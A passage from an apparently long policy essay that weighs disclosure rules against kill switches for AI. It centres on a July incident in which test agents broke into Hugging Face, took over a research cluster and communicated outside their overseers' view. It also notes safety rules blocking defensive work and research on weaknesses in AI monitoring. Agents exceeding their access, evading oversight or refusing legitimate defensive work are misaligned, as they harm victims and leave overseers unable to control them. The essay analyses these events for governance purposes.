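Someone also has to decide in advance what the people on the list should do. Kahana, the Stanford research fellow, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". A rule requiring companies to publish those policies would at least reveal which companies had none.

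Disclosure can also show whether the mechanism works. A company could report the date of its last shutdown test, how long the test took and whether anything failed. One test isn't enough, because a mechanism that fails one time in ten will pass a single test 90% of the time. Monthly tests for a year would have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of revealing the fault, and weekly tests would have a chance of more than 99%. These figures assume that failures are independent and that the tests resemble a real emergency, so a company that always tested at quiet times with its best engineers present would learn less.

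A test result is also much harder to write vaguely than a safety framework. A customer, an insurer or a member of Congress can understand a sentence like "The run stopped after two and a half hours."

The last benefit is legal. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter and Cullen O'Keefe (2026) argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A hospital suing over an agent's break-in would have to show whose agent it was and what the company behind it had known. Without records, it might not be able to show either.

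Better evidence could make companies more willing to use their switches. In the earlier calculation, a company that expected to pay for a tenth of the harm waited to shut its system down until an alarm was 80% likely to be real. If better records raised its expected share to a quarter, it would act at 32%. But the company would also have a reason to keep fewer records, so a disclosure rule has to require companies to keep records as well as release them.

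### Opening the black box

Advocates of disclosure often talk about opening a black box, which conflates two reasons why outsiders can't see how a system works. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies how people understand algorithms, distinguished deliberate corporate secrecy from the mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason. A law can end the secrecy by ordering a company to hand over its documents, but it can't make the company explain a model that its own engineers don't understand.

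Publishing a model's weights is the most complete way to disclose it, but also does the most to prevent its shutdown, because the developer can no longer switch off the copies. Readers may still have no idea how the model works, since the weights are just a very long list of numbers.

Some critics of the black-box image think that seeing inside a machine matters less than asking who built it, for whose benefit and on what assumptions. That advice works quite well for the part of the kill switch debate that concerns human decisions. Whoever decided to restart OpenAI's tests on 7 July presumably had reasons, and an investigator could ask what they were without having to interpret a model's billions of numbers.

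A log of everything an agent did can also be too long to be useful. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the July attack, most of which failed. At ten seconds per action, a person would need about 49 hours to read them all. Hugging Face's team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to help fight the attack, but the models' safety rules blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A regulator that received such a log would probably also need help from an AI model.

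### Gaps in monitoring

A company can report only what it has noticed, so disclosure depends on what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls "monitorability". AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The primer adds that many monitoring techniques are new and have limits that researchers don't understand well.

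Two recent findings suggest that companies will miss things they ought to report. Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring as of 21 July, before the company finished making changes. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

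Poor monitoring harms disclosure more than it harms kill switches. Nobody will use a kill switch without noticing a reason to, but an operator can stop an agent on a suspicion and find out later what was wrong, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts intends. A regulator can do very little with a report that says only "something seemed odd".

Direct access to a company's systems and staff is one way to learn what its reports leave out. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They studied how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI removed some material from the published report, but METR says none of it was important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

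OpenAI had agreed to this investigation, but a company with more to hide could have refused. This is the main argument for requiring such access by law.

Outsiders can sometimes study a system's behaviour without any access to it. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube employee, wrote a program that recorded which videos the site recommended, and found signs that it favoured divisive and sensational ones. He didn't need to see the recommendation code. Independent researchers also discovered, as Winter's essay notes, that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software, in May. This approach works when a system leaves public traces, but it wouldn't have revealed messages that agents were leaving each other inside OpenAI's network.

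### Restaurants and warning labels

Other industries have longer experience of compulsory disclosure, with mixed results. In the late 1990s Los Angeles County began making restaurants display their hygiene grade, a letter from A to C, near the entrance. Inspection scores rose. Researchers later disputed whether fewer people got food poisoning, and some suspected that inspectors had become more generous. But displaying the grades did make restaurant owners care about them, because a customer could read one in a second and eat somewhere else.

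California's Proposition 65 has been much less successful at informing people. It requires businesses to warn the public about chemicals that can cause cancer or harm reproduction. A business risks penalties for leaving out a warning but usually not for adding an unnecessary one, so warnings appear on a wide range of products and buildings, and most people ignore them. The law has led some manufacturers to remove chemicals, largely to avoid the warning or a lawsuit.

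A long safety framework is more like a Proposition 65 notice than a restaurant hygiene grade. Few customers will read it, and a lawyer can add qualifications to protect the company. A shutdown-test result could be more like the grade if every company measured it the same way. An insurer could then compare two developers and choose the one that stops its agents faster.

The comparison with restaurants fails for people harmed by an AI system they didn't buy. A diner can avoid a restaurant with a C grade, but Hugging Face couldn't have protected itself by choosing a different AI supplier, because it hadn't bought the agents that broke in. Disclosure protects people in that position only if a regulator or court acts on what is disclosed.

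### The July incident under each remedy

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., AISI, May 2026) divides oversight into auditing a model before people use it, monitoring it while it runs and investigating incidents afterwards. A similar division by time shows what each remedy could have done about the July incident.

| | Disclosure | Shutdown mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Before, from May to 7 July | An outside evaluator might have asked about the late May sighting or the 27 June alarm. Hugging Face might have had a warning about exposed credentials. | OpenAI could have ended the test on 27 June, but its staff decided against it. |
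| During, from 8 to 19 July | OpenAI had not noticed the break-in, so it had nothing to report. | OpenAI could have stopped the agents, but didn't know that it needed to. |
| After, from 19 July | Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it. Other victims could check their own systems. | OpenAI ended the tests, removed the agents' accounts and locked away the model. |

On 27 June, neither disclosure nor a shutdown mechanism would have been enough alone. An evaluator who could see the alarm but had no power to stop the run could have asked questions and received the same reassurance that the staff gave each other. An official with the power to order a stop would not have known about the alarm. Somebody with both might have ended the run, which would have made the break-in at Hugging Face less likely. The break-in would still have been possible, because OpenAI might have restarted the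 tests within days, as it did after the July outage.

During the attack, the most useful disclosure would have come from the victim, Hugging Face. The agents turned back to OpenAI's network between 13 and 19 July and eventually gained full control of a research cluster. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't recognise its own agents in the announcement. It might have recognised them sooner if Hugging Face had privately sent the technical traces to the large AI developers. This is speculation, but banks and software companies already share warnings this way. Existing AI laws put the duty to report on developers, but in this case the developer learned that its agents were responsible only after the victim had announced the attack.

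A faster switch would have made little difference in July. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came eleven days after they had returned to the internet, and staff began stopping the tests that same day. In the September escape, the alarm came within minutes but the shutdown took hours, so a working switch would have removed over 90% of the delay. A remedy based on only one of these incidents would probably be wrong for the other.

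Disclosure was most useful after the break-in, although it was slow and untidy. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, which came to 23 pages when Forlini printed it. The next day, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement. Readers needed both documents, because only OpenAI's update named the software through which the agents had reached the internet. OpenAI also revealed that the agents had got into four accounts on four other services, and promised to tell the services' owners.

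Both companies had to correct or clarify what they had published. OpenAI first described the main model as "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like a product about to go on sale, then said a week later that it was an internal prototype. Hugging Face amended its report to make clear that the cloud company Modal had not itself been hacked; the weak point was an unsecured application run by one of Modal's customers. A 24-hour reporting deadline would produce more mistakes like these. They are worth accepting in a confidential warning to possible victims, but less so in a public statement that names a company.

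OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, 44 days after the break-in ended. Other developers could learn from it that agents may find ways to communicate that nobody gave them. A shutdown switch could not have provided that information, which might prevent a similar incident elsewhere.

### Who wants which

Wintermeier comes closest to wanting disclosure instead of a switch. His view fits those who think talk of rogue machines lets companies avoid questions about their own decisions. Sinha, for example, argues that the usual metaphors misdirect public concern. John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute takes a related position, treating transparency as the starting point. Relying on disclosure gives no official the power to shut down a company's product, and it directs attention to the months before an incident, when prevention is easiest. But it provides no way to stop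 a system if an incident happens anyway.

ControlAI wants the kill switch first, together with a cap on computing power. It says the cap would halt the riskiest work while leaving 99% of useful AI development alone, though the figure is the campaign group's own. Lieu and Moran's House bill similarly contains detailed shutdown powers and very little routine disclosure. Frazier and Lisa Klaassen cite a September poll that gives this position some support. Half of American adults said AI development should be paused, and people who want a pause are unlikely to accept a quarterly risk summary instead.

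Prioritizing a kill switch makes sense if a serious emergency could happen before a disclosure system is working. But without information, an official will either not use the switch or guess when to use it. The June order that took Fable 5 offline worldwide shows how much disruption a poorly informed shutdown can cause.

Governor Newsom wants both, and his September order combined independent oversight with work on a kill switch. Anthropic's Jack Clark similarly said that an outside party should be able to verify the switch. Hadfield described the off switch as a governance problem in 2023 and now advises Newsom on the order. Baker thinks the idea of a single switch is reductive, and Kahana would accept a collection of switches, but both agree that better monitoring is essential for catching incidents early.

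Combining disclosure rules with a shutdown power has a drawback that supporters don't discuss enough. If reporting a near miss could lead the same office to shut down a company's main product, the company's lawyers would want the report to say as little as possible. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem by having pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA rather than to the regulator that punishes pilots. An AI law could likewise send near-miss reports to an office that had no power to fine anyone or order a shutdown, and that would raise the alarm only when it saw an immediate danger. Companies would probably be franker, but the official who could order a shutdown would know a little less.
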